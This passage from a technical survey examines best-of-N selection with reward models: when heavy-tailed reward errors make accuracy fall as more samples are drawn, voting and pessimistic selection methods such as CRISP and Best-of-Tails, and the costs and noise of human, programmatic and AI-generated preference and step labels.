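One more sample changes the outcome only if it scores higher than all the earlier ones, so its value depends on whether Q is rising or falling around rank N / (N + 1), which is 0.9 for nine samples and 0.99 for 99. Gui and colleagues prove that accuracy can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, and that the accuracy curve never has more turning points than Q. They also show that a defect in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect while N is much smaller than 1/δ, so a test with 32 answers per question would barely reveal a problem confined to the top 0.1%.

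### Light and heavy error tails

Whether Q falls at the highest scores depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Like Wen and colleagues, Gui and colleagues start by treating the score as true quality plus an independent error. Suppose correct answers have quality 1, wrong answers have quality 0, and half of all answers are correct. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is correct, for three error distributions with a scale of 1.

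| Error distribution | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 55% |

A correct answer scores 20 if its error is 19, and a wrong one scores 20 if its error is 20. Under a normal distribution, the larger error is hundreds of millions of times less likely, so the answer is almost certainly correct. Under a Laplace distribution, the larger error is about 2.7 times less likely, whatever the score. Student's t distribution has heavy tails, so very large errors are not especially rare. Errors of 19 and 20 are almost equally likely under it, and a score of 20 is hardly any evidence of correctness.

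Accuracy keeps rising with N when errors are normal and levels off when they are Laplace. When errors are heavy-tailed, accuracy peaks and eventually falls back to that of a single sample. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N in the Student's t example is 11.

These results assume that errors are equally large for right and wrong answers. If they are larger for wrong answers, even normal errors can make best-of-N worse than a single sample. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give correct and wrong answers separate normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), so the standard deviation matters more as n grows. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the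 best wrong score catches up with the best correct one at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the larger standard deviation is 1.3, n* is about 259. The formula shows how a reward model can work well with ten samples and badly with a thousand, but a small error in measuring the spread changes n* greatly.

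### How often accuracy falls in practice

In 2021, with the first reward models for mathematics, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on school problems rose up to 400 samples and then fell. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the reward model scored highly, and settled on 100 samples, which gave most of the benefit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a larger reward model in place of human judgement and found a similar rise and fall. In the mathematics experiments of Brown and colleagues, described earlier, accuracy levelled off but did not fall. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) that imperfect checks, such as unit tests that some wrong programs pass, limit what repeated sampling can achieve.

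Gui and colleagues used Frick and colleagues' PPE answers to test how common the problem is. They calculated accuracy for up to 32 samples in 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five subjects. In 59 combinations, the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming.

Only one of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, met the researchers' strict test for a rise followed by a fall. Its accuracy peaked with two samples and was 5.9 points lower with 32. Three others reduced accuracy from the second sample onwards, and with 32 samples they were 7.6 to 17.1 points less accurate than a single random answer. The remaining two lost about 4 points, though these estimates are less certain.

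On the programming questions, the six reward models could barely tell right programs from wrong ones anywhere in the rankings, not just at the top. Their ranking accuracies were 39% to 54%. Low ranking accuracy predicted which combinations would benefit from fewer samples almost as well as the tail measure did. The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often had valid syntax and a written description of the function. This is consistent with a preference for polished code but does not prove one.

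The result also depends on which model generated the answers. When Eurus-RM-7B ranked programs from Llama-3-8B, the top four were correct 13.0 points more often than that generator's average program, but when it ranked programs from Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were correct 12.7 points less often than average. Averaging over generators can therefore hide a drop in accuracy that matters to someone who uses only one of them.

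Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500 and GSM8K and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received the question and answer in the normal format, accuracy did not fall by a statistically reliable amount as samples were added in any of the eight combinations of dataset and reward model. When a Tulu reward model received only the answer, accuracy on MATH500 peaked at four samples and fell by 6.0 points by 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder did not cause a reliable fall, so the unusual input format, rather than the missing question, may have caused the drop.

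With other reward models, accuracy in mathematics can fall as more answers are sampled. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model from 2023 to choose among answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two small, newer Skywork models.

Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers to each problem, covering 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which is the condition for accuracy to eventually fall as more answers are sampled. Accuracy fell in some of these settings, particularly often with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

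The two sets of results are compatible. Gui and colleagues averaged over questions and mostly stopped at 32 samples, while Yano and colleagues went far beyond that and looked at individual problems. Accuracy can fall on some problems while the average is still rising. With a reward model that ranks reasonably well, accuracy is therefore more likely to level off than to fall over a few dozen samples. Anyone planning to draw hundreds of samples needs to test at that scale, and programming tasks need testing even for small N.

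### Voting does better on easy questions and worse on hard ones

An average can also hide differences between easy and hard questions. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) sorted the MATH500 questions into five groups by how often the generator, Qwen2.5-3B, was right in ten attempts. Group 1 holds questions it got right at least nine times, and group 5 those it got right at most once. They drew 128 answers per question and chose among them by majority vote, with a Skywork outcome reward model, or with a Skywork process reward model. The table gives the percentage of questions solved.

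| Method | Group 1 (easiest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 (hardest) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 98.8 | 98.8 | 80.4 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 65.4 |
| Best-of-128, outcome model | 99.4 | 92.8 | 69.6 | 58.5 | 17.3 | 67.8 |
| Best-of-128, process model | 88.3 | 71.1 | 78.6 | 53.8 | 21.8 | 62.2 |

The process model solved four times as many of the hardest questions as the vote, but its losses on the two easiest groups were larger than this gain. Using the vote for groups 1 to 3, the outcome model for group 4 and the process model for group 5 would have solved 71.0%. A user does not know in advance which group a question belongs to, but Li and colleagues found that the number of different final answers among the samples is a useful guide to difficulty.

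Part of this pattern comes from how Li and colleagues formed the groups. If the generator is right nine times out of ten, the most common answer is almost bound to be correct, and no other method can do much better. If it is right once in ten attempts or never, the vote will nearly always fail. They therefore repeated the comparison using the dataset's own difficulty levels. At the easiest level, voting solved 93% of questions, the outcome model 86% and the process model 79%. At the hardest level, voting solved 37%, the outcome model 38% and the process model 46%. Both models still did worse than voting on easy questions, and only the process model was clearly better on hard ones.

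The harm also varies between datasets. On GSM8K, the same process model scored only 1.4 points below the vote in the easiest group, and it scored higher overall (87.8% versus 83.2%).

Li and colleagues trace many of the failures to rare wrong answers. For each question, they found the highest-scoring wrong solution and counted how many samples shared its final answer. In most cases, fewer than five did. They suggest that rare answers differ from the reward model's training data, so their scores are less reliable. Chance probably contributes too, because wrong samples often reach many different answers, so even a random choice among them would often be a rare one. In either case, counting how many samples agree provides useful information that the top score doesn't.

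The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the generator draws its tokens, has a related effect. As Li and colleagues raised it, best-of-N accuracy fell steadily, while majority-vote accuracy and coverage stayed roughly stable up to a temperature of about 0.9. Higher temperatures spread the wrong answers over more possibilities. Majority vote still works well because scattered wrong answers rarely outnumber the correct one, but best-of-N fails if even one wrong answer scores higher than the correct one. A temperature that maximises coverage may therefore be too high for best-of-N, so it makes sense to tune the temperature and N together.

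### Adding up the scores of matching answers

A weighted vote uses both kinds of information. It adds up the scores of all samples that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. In the earlier six-sample example, where 18 is correct, the totals are:

- 18: 0.62 + 0.58 + 0.55 = 1.75
- 24: 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00
- 20: 0.91

The weighted vote returns 18, and the polished solution F no longer wins. Majority vote also returns 18, so the reward model doesn't improve the result here.

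Now suppose that 24 is correct. The reward model gives the two solutions that reach 24 scores of 0.85 and 0.80, and the three that reach 18 scores of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40. F still scores 0.91. The totals are now 1.65 for 24, 1.35 for 18 and 0.91 for 20. The weighted vote returns the correct answer, 24, while majority vote returns 18 and best-of-six returns 20.

The weighted vote has trouble picking a correct answer that appears only once. If 20 were correct, its single score of 0.91 would beat three matching wrong answers only if their scores averaged less than about 0.30.

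Unlike best-of-N, a weighted vote depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. In the altered example, adding 1 to every score changes the totals to 4.35 for the answer 18 and 3.65 for 24, so the wrong answer wins. Adding a very large number to every score would turn the weighted vote into an ordinary majority vote. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero and can be negative, so the user has to rescale them before voting, for example to between 0 and 1 within each question, and check that the scale works.

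Cobbe and colleagues used a simpler method, a majority vote among only the highest-scoring solutions. A vote among the top four of the six samples returns 18 in the original example and 24 in the altered one. The method uses only the order of the scores, so they don't need rescaling, but the user has to choose how many solutions get a vote.

### CRISP: weighted votes with guided sampling

Li and colleagues built a method called CRISP (Clustered Reward Integration with Stepwise Prefixing) around the weighted vote. It works in rounds:

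1. The generator writes 16 solutions at a temperature of 0.7.
2. The method groups them by final answer. If they all agree, it returns that answer and stops.
3. Otherwise it adds up the rescaled reward scores in each group.
4. It takes the best solution from each leading group, keeps its first steps, and has the generator write new endings from there.
5. It adds the new solutions to the old ones and scores the groups again. After a few rounds, it returns the top-scoring solution from the leading group.

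Stopping when all samples agree prevents the reward model from changing the generator's answer on easy questions. Summing the scores makes a rare wrong answer less likely to be chosen, and reusing the first steps limits how much the solutions vary.

The main comparison covers GSM8K, MATH500 and OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. Two of the methods, Monte Carlo tree search and beam search, use the reward model during generation. Monte Carlo tree search explores different next steps and returns to the promising ones, while beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions. Majority vote, best-of-N and the weighted vote used 32 samples. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with "outcome" and "process" indicating the type of reward model.

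| Method | Qwen2.5-3B: GSM8K | MATH500 | Olympiad | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | MATH500 | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 78 | 46 | 24 | 85 | 38 | 11 |
| Majority vote | 83 | 64 | 31 | 91 | 57 | 16 |
| Best-of-32, outcome | 83 | 65 | 31 | 91 | 47 | 18 |
| Best-of-32, process | 87 | 61 | 34 | 95 | 62 | 23 |
| Weighted vote, outcome | 83 | 67 | 31 | 89 | 53 | 20 |
| Weighted vote, process | 86 | 60 | 36 | 94 | 62 | 24 |
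| Tree search, outcome | 92 | 67 | 34 | 90 | 43 | 13 |
| Tree search, process | 95 | 71 | 31 | 95 | 57 | 19 |
| Beam search | 95 | 73 | 34 | 94 | 56 | 15 |
| CRISP, outcome | 91 | 70 | 36 | 89 | 49 | 18 |
| CRISP, process | 96 | 76 | 39 | 95 | 67 | 26 |

With the process model, CRISP had the best result in every column, with one tie. It was less reliable with the outcome model. On MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B, it solved 49% of problems, compared with 57% for a majority vote, which needs no reward model. The weighted vote alone was on average less than one point better than best-of-32, but it raised accuracy in the worst case from 47% to 53%.

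Small differences in the table mean little because scores vary between runs. Li and colleagues repeated the MATH500 test five times with Qwen2.5-3B and the process model, and best-of-N scores ranged from 61% to 70%. CRISP ranged from 75% to 78%, so its advantage there is real. The averages were 76.8% for CRISP, 71.4% for tree search, 68.6% for the weighted vote and 65.2% for best-of-N.

Most of the advantage seems to come from how CRISP generates solutions. In a separate test, it solved 78% of problems with the process model. This fell to 72% without reusing first steps, 75% without summing scores and 76% without early stopping. Someone who already has a fixed set of answers can still sum scores but would miss the largest part of the gain.

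CRISP used about as many tokens per question as best-of-N on MATH500 (11,535 versus 11,550) and 45% fewer on GSM8K, where early stopping helps more often. It was slower on both benchmarks (91 seconds versus 59 on MATH500) because each round can't start until the previous one finishes.

Li and colleagues also compare CRISP with generators trained to write long reasoning. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model, CRISP solved 79% of the mathematics problems and the long-reasoning version 88%, but CRISP did better on common-sense questions, 72% to 65%. They report about 990 tokens for CRISP on mathematics and 9,600 for the long-reasoning model. The claimed saving of up to 90% is doubtful, because 990 tokens is less than a tenth of CRISP's total in the cost comparison and is probably the length of a single solution.

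### Pessimistic selection

Pessimistic methods reduce the influence of extreme scores. They don't rely on matching final answers, so they also work for essays and programs. One such method, soft best-of-N, picks an answer at random with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N.

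Huang, Block and colleagues proposed a more cautious rule, inference-time pessimism, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). Its weights grow only in proportion to the score. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, connect the two rules with one formula:

weight = (1 + (α − 1) r/λ)^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(r/λ), which gives soft best-of-N. For α = 2 it is 1 + r/λ, which gives the linear rule. In the original six-sample example with λ = 0.1, soft best-of-N picks the wrong solution F 85% of the time, and the linear rule picks it 24% of the time. The linear rule returns a correct answer 48% of the time, slightly less often than a random pick. It never picks F more than 25% of the time, however small λ is, so it would also usually miss F if F were the only correct solution.

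The Best-of-Tails method chooses α for each question from the top scores. If many answers have scores close to the maximum, it moves α towards 2, and if high scores are rare, towards 1. Hsu and colleagues call the first case a "heavy tail", which is different from the heavy-tailed errors discussed above. They tested three generators with up to 1,024 samples. As the number of samples grew, the accuracy of ordinary and soft best-of-N typically rose and then fell, while the accuracy of the linear rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the linear rule and did not fall later.

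The method needs no correctness labels for each new question, but it has settings to tune, and its estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples. A more basic limit is that the same set of scores can occur whether the top answers are right or wrong, so the scores alone cannot show whether caution is necessary. Gui and colleagues tried to predict failures from the spread of the top scores and did worse than chance. They did not test the measure that Best-of-Tails uses, so their result casts doubt on the method but does not refute it.

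Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's hidden representation of ordinary answers from the generator. The network's predictions are worse for unfamiliar answers, so the size of its error indicates how unusual an answer is. The adjusted score is

adjusted score = r − λ × prediction error.

The table shows accuracy at the best N before the arrow and accuracy with 512 samples after it. The network was trained only on GSM8K. BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult questions from outside mathematics.

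| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Adjusted score | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Smallest prediction error, no reward score | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the fall on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward score altogether worked best.

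Formatting may explain part of the gain. The generator had to end its answer in a fixed format, and in the researchers' example the penalty favours a solution that follows the format over one that doesn't. The accuracy of about 12% on MATH500 is also strangely low, since a smaller model from the same family solved 22.6% with one sample in Park and colleagues' experiments. Many of the failures were probably answers that the checking program could not read. The table also omits majority vote, which favours typical answers without an extra network.

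### Setting the rule and the cap on held-out questions

The scored answers from the 32-sample test are enough to compare all these rules, except those that generate new solutions as they go. They also give the accuracy of best-of-N for every N up to 32 without further sampling. The user sorts the K answers to a question from lowest to highest score and calculates

V(N) = Σⱼ cⱼ × C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N),

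where cⱼ is 1 if the answer in position j is correct and 0 otherwise, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that answer j has the highest score in a random set of N. For the original six samples, it reproduces the fall in accuracy given earlier. Averaging over questions gives the full curve, but it says nothing about N above 32.

The best rule and the best N will look better than they are on the questions used to choose them, so the user should choose on one half of the questions and measure accuracy on the other. Gui and colleagues did this for their 65 combinations. If the four highest-scoring answers in the first half were correct less often than average, they set N to the value that worked best there. Otherwise they kept N at 32. On the other half, capping N this way raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six programming combinations where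 the top-scoring answers did badly, and by 0.85 points on average over all 65. A form of soft best-of-N tuned on the same data raised it by 9.2 and 0.7 points. In four of the six cases, the best N was 1, which means not using the reward model.

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. After at least 32 samples, it fits two normal distributions to the scores for a question, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops if n* is no larger than the number of samples already drawn. At an average of 1,024 samples, it reached 33.9% accuracy, compared with at most 32.2% for five versions of an earlier stopping rule. But scores often are not normally distributed. With one Skywork model, the wrong answers' scores passed a test for normality on only 9% of the problems examined. The rule also fails if wrong answers score higher on average, as they probably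 did in several of the programming combinations, where a cap was most needed.

The held-out comparison should decide between rules, but the type of task can help determine which to try first. For numbers or multiple-choice answers, a weighted vote is a sensible first choice, with majority vote as the baseline. Plain best-of-N suits tasks where correct answers are rare and the reward model ranks well, and it is the simplest option for text that a program cannot group into matching answers. If best-of-N accuracy starts to fall as N increases within the range under consideration, capping N is the remedy that needs the least compute, because it also reduces the number of samples. Pessimistic selection is worth trying when a cap would reduce coverage too much. Calibrated probabilities can set a different N for each question, but a single cap for the whole task needs much less data.

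## What labelled data costs, and cheaper ways to get it

If no selection rule makes a reward model pick well enough, the user can train a better model, which takes labelled answers. A label can cost from a fraction of a cent to tens of dollars, depending mostly on whether a program, a crowd worker or a specialist supplies it.

### Labels from known answers

Labelling answers "correct" or "incorrect" costs almost nothing when the questions already have an answer key. An exact checker marks the answers, so the developer pays only to generate them. Programs labelled all 81,760 answers in PPE, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. At an assumed 500 tokens per answer and $1 per million tokens, generating that many would cost about $41. Such labels also yield preference pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models.

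Using a program to check answers avoids disagreement between raters, but the labels still contain errors, because the program may misread an unusual format or accept a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

Writing a new answer key can be expensive. If a specialist charges $111 an hour and takes an hour to write and solve one question, and the generator answers it 32 times, each label costs about $3.50. A reward model learns less from those 32 labels than it would from one label on each of 32 questions.

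### Preference pairs from crowd workers and experts

For *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), researchers paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $720 for 2,000 comparisons, or $0.36 each. *HRLAIF* (2024) puts the price of having three people judge a pair at ¥6.3, a little under $1. Large buyers seem to pay more. Meta collected over a million comparisons for its *Llama 2* (2023) chat models. *Alignment-as-a-service*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, extrapolated from public contracts to estimate that these cost $6–10 million, which works out to up to $10 per comparison.

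The agreement rate of 72.6% among the InstructGPT labellers, mentioned earlier, gives a rough idea of how many such labels are wrong. Suppose every pair has a right label, each rater finds it with probability a, and the raters err independently. Two raters then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 72.6% implies that a is about 0.84, so roughly one label in six is wrong.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA that relies partly on specialists. It has 40,476 pairs, including 4,918 on science and mathematics, whose raters needed a relevant degree, and 8,857 on programming, whose raters needed work experience in software engineering. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale and wrote a short justification. A reward model trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about ten points above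 the previous best, so a fairly small dataset of careful labels on varied, difficult prompts can produce a much better reward model.

The raters' agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.89. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For comparison, 72.6% agreement on a choice between two options gives a kappa of about 0.45. But the figure of 0.89 overstates how much the raters agreed. Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgements per pair that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those three differed widely. If five raters gave −2, −1, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer, the final data would include only the three negative scores, which nearly match, and leave out the two raters who preferred the second answer. The weighting also gives small disagreements little penalty.

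NVIDIA's researchers give no price, but current pay allows a rough estimate. On 5 December 2026 the job board AITraining.jobs, in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), reported a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates. The Swedish business site Dagens PS, in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, reports an average of $111 an hour at Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor advertises $110–250 an hour for doctors and $60–150 for lawyers. If a comparison takes ten minutes, it costs about $8 at the job board's median and $18.50 at Mercor's average, before the vendor's fee. At that speed, the roughly 121,000 judgements that remain in HelpSteer3 would take about 20,000 hours and cost about $1 million at $50 an hour.

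### Human labels on every step

PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues used to train their process reward model, is the best-known set of human step labels. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), labellers produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after the researchers removed quality-control items and steps that labellers could not judge. These solutions cover only about 12,000 problems.

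Before joining the main phase, each labeller had to mark 30 test solutions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed more test problems into the work and dropped labellers whose quality slipped. The 75% was an entry requirement, so it does not measure how often two labellers agreed on the finished data.

The paper gives no price for the labels. At five minutes per solution and $50 an hour, labelling all 101,599 solutions would cost about $420,000. That is more than $4 per solution, or roughly $0.40 per step, since each solution has about 11 steps. The labels still had to be checked.

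### A budget for 50,000 pairs

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of one human preference at $1 to more than $10 as of 2026. Its author, Nathan Lambert, also writes Interconnects and gave the lecture mentioned above, so these sources are not independent. The table applies both ends of the range to 50,000 pairs and assumes that each rater is right 84% of the time.

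| Plan | Judgements | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $10 each | Expected wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, with a second on a tenth of the pairs | 55,000 | $55,000 | $550,000 | 8,200 |
| Two raters, with a third where they disagree | 113,700 | $113,700 | $1,137,000 | 3,600 |
| Three raters on every pair | 150,000 | $150,000 | $1,500,000 | 3,600 |

The second rater in the first plan helps measure agreement but does little to correct the labels. With 5,000 double-rated pairs, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 0.6 percentage points. With 500, it would be about two points, which is still precise enough to notice a bad batch. For a majority of three, a third rater is needed only when the first two disagree, because a third opinion cannot change the result otherwise. This costs about a quarter less than having three raters label every pair.

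For training data, it is probably better to pay for one rater per pair and label more pairs, since random errors average out. Extra raters per pair are worth the money for a test set.

Real projects also waste some of the data they buy. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer throws out much of the first batches while the instructions are still changing. If a fifth of all judgements go unused, each usable one costs a quarter more. *Futures of the data foundry business model* (Interconnects) describes a six-week purchase of preference data at Hugging Face that brought no meaningful improvement because the team did not yet have a training process that could use it.

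### Why labels age

A preference label records which of two particular texts was preferred. When a developer replaces the generator, the new one can answer the same prompts, but the old labels do not rank its answers. Interconnects gives this as the main reason a vendor cannot buy one large dataset and sell it repeatedly to companies training different models.

A reward model trained on HelpSteer3 has to score answers unlike those it learned from. The dataset's answers came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, such as Gemma 2 and Mistral Large 2. None of these models was trained to write long reasoning before answering, but many current generators are. The dataset therefore has few examples of the mistakes those generators make, so the reward model may give a high score to a polished error of a new kind.

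As generators improve, the same payment for labels also buys less information about which answer is better. Over the 14 weekly batches for *Llama 2*, Meta kept replacing the model that wrote the answers with a better one. The share of pairs that raters called nearly equal rose sharply, while the share with a clear winner fell.

An answer key stays useful for much longer, because it depends only on the question. The developer can sample answers from the new generator and have the program mark them, paying only for the computation. The key loses its value only when the questions become too easy or leak into training data.

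Changing the questions may do less harm than changing the generator. Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models on 234 problems from recent science and mathematics exams. When the process reward model picked from 100 samples per problem, 72.9% of its picks were correct, compared with 61.3% for majority vote, even though its step labels covered only mathematics. But the same generator wrote both the training solutions and the test samples, so the test does not show how the reward model would have handled another generator's mistakes.

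### What reward models memorise

More labels help only if the reward model learns something general from them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much of the learning is specific to the training pairs. They trained a small reward model, built from Llama-3.2-1B, on 25 different subsets of the same data. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. The memorisation of a pair is then

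P(correct order, pair in training) − P(correct order, pair held out).

If the reward model gives the chosen answer an average probability of 0.95 after training on the pair and 0.55 otherwise, memorisation is 0.40.

Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets of human preferences, PRISM with about 58,000 pairs and Community with 137,000. In both, pairs whose two answers received very different scores from raters were among the most memorised. They call this a misallocation because a good reward model would learn general rules for the easy pairs and memorise only the difficult exceptions. In PRISM, however, the training loss included the size of the score gap, which probably explains part of the result there.

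The reward models also learned facts about how the researchers had collected the data. In PRISM, where the answers came from 21 language models, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which model had written an answer. The reward models generally scored some language models' answers higher, and had to memorise the pairs in which a usually weaker model won. This is another reason why labels become less useful over time, because learning to recognise 21 old models is useless or misleading when scoring answers from a new one.

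Length had a similar effect. The reward models tended to favour the longer of two unseen answers, and memorised the training pairs in which a short answer had won. A developer who tests on held-out pairs from the same dataset will miss much of this, because the same writers and habits appear in both the training and test pairs. The experiment covered only preference labels. With correctness labels on answers from a single generator, a reward model can't use who wrote the answer as a clue, though length can still predict correctness.

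### Step labels from repeated continuation

If developers know the final answer to a problem, they can use a model instead of people to label the steps of a solution. Math-Shepherd popularised this method. The model continues the solution several times from the end of each step, as in Park and colleagues' measurements of success rates. Under the simplest rule, a step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the known answer. Relabelling all of PRM800K with eight continuations per step would take 8.7 million continuations. If they average 250 tokens, this would cost about $2,200 at $1 per million tokens, compared with hundreds of thousands of dollars for human labelling.

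These labels measure whether the language model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is right. Suppose a step contains an error, but the model corrects it and reaches the right answer in 20% of continuations. With eight continuations, there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds, so the wrong step is usually labelled "correct". If the step is right but the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed, there is a 66% chance that all eight fail and the step is labelled "wrong".

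Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team studied this noise in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Reward models trained on continuation labels were worse at finding wrong steps than models trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. To reduce the noise, the team kept only the examples where the continuations and the judge agreed on where the error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, so the clean labels cost more than the raw price.

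The error rate varies with the task. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) checked 450 continuation-based labels by hand for a reward model that helps write software tests, and changed 46 of them, or 10%.

Comparing steps instead of labelling each one can reduce the noise. In *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) generated several possible next steps from the same point and paired two of them only if their success rates differed by at least 0.375. About 6,000 school mathematics problems yielded 100,000 pairs, less than a quarter of Math-Shepherd's training data. When choosing among 64 solutions from Mistral-7B, their reward model picked a correct answer for 82.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 74.9% for Math-Shepherd and 67.6% for majority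 vote. Most of this advantage disappeared with WizardMath-7B, a stronger generator, where the scores were 90.1%, 89.2% and 88.9%.

The threshold also lets through some differences that are due to chance. If two steps each have a true success rate of 50% and the developer runs eight continuations from each, there is a 21% chance that the measured rates will differ by 0.375 or more.

A proof checker can label steps without any continuations. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a written proof into Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every inference. The translation is the weak point. In one of the paper's examples, the mathematics is sound, but the step gets an error label because the Lean version refers to a theorem in a form that the software library does not accept.

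### AI labels with human checks

A language model can also judge pairs directly. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The gap has since grown, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* now puts an AI preference below $0.01. At that price, AI labels for 50,000 pairs cost less than $500. Having people check a tenth of them at $10 each would add $50,000.

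AI labels are least reliable on problems the labeller cannot solve. In *HRLAIF*, GPT-3.5 labelled mathematics answers correctly only 55.6% of the time when the researchers simply asked for its preference, and 80% when they broke the judgement into stages. Current models are far better at mathematics, but some questions will be too hard for any labeller, and its errors on them will be systematic. Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. A reward model trained on such labels will probably learn the same bias.

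A high overall agreement rate can hide this. *PRO-Step* (2026) used the open model QwQ-32B to label the steps of a system that searches for information before answering. The researchers' own labels on 50 examples matched QwQ's 84% of the time. In a second audit, which compared QwQ's labels with those of a more advanced model, kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but 0.12, barely above chance, for reasoning steps. The researchers blame the instruction, which asked whether a step added useful new information.

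The largest public effort of this kind is Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025), the family of reward models that appears in several of the earlier tests. Its developers gathered 40 million preference pairs and labelled them in two stages. In the first, people verified a small set using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled more pairs by following similar human-verified examples. The developers trained a reward model on these pairs, looked for the kinds of pair it got wrong, and sent more of those to the human checkers. In the second stage, reward models from the first stage filtered the remaining pairs without human help, mostly by keeping labels that matched their predictions. Training used 26 million pairs.

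Filtering by agreement removes many random errors but not those that the labels and the filtering model share, and it may throw out correct labels on unusual pairs. The Skywork models' tendency to score confident wrong answers above hedged right ones, described earlier, may be one such shared error.

### Repeated AI checks without known answers

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) produced step labels without human labellers or an answer key. One language model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution 16 times, and each step got the majority label. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 63,000 of the checks.

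The test was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions. In each, a model has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones.

| Source of the training labels | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 |
| One check, with the known answer supplied | 66.4 |
| Vote of 16 checks on each step | 67.5 |

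Rahman and colleagues suggest that the known answer biased the checker, which tended to approve flawed steps when the final answer was right and to reject sound steps when it was wrong. The labels made with the answer key do not appear to have used 16 votes, so the comparison does not show that answer keys are useless. ProcessBench also does not measure how well a reward model picks among samples.

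The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves, without seeing the AI labels. A single check agreed with their labels on 76% of steps, and the vote of 16 agreed on 89%. If each check were right 76% of the time and the errors were independent, the vote would be right about 99% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from the researchers' own mistakes, but most of it probably comes from steps that Qwen3-32B misjudges every time, which more votes cannot fix. The method also depends on a checker that is usually right, and the experiments cover only mathematics, where such a checker is easiest to get.

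### Choosing which answers to label

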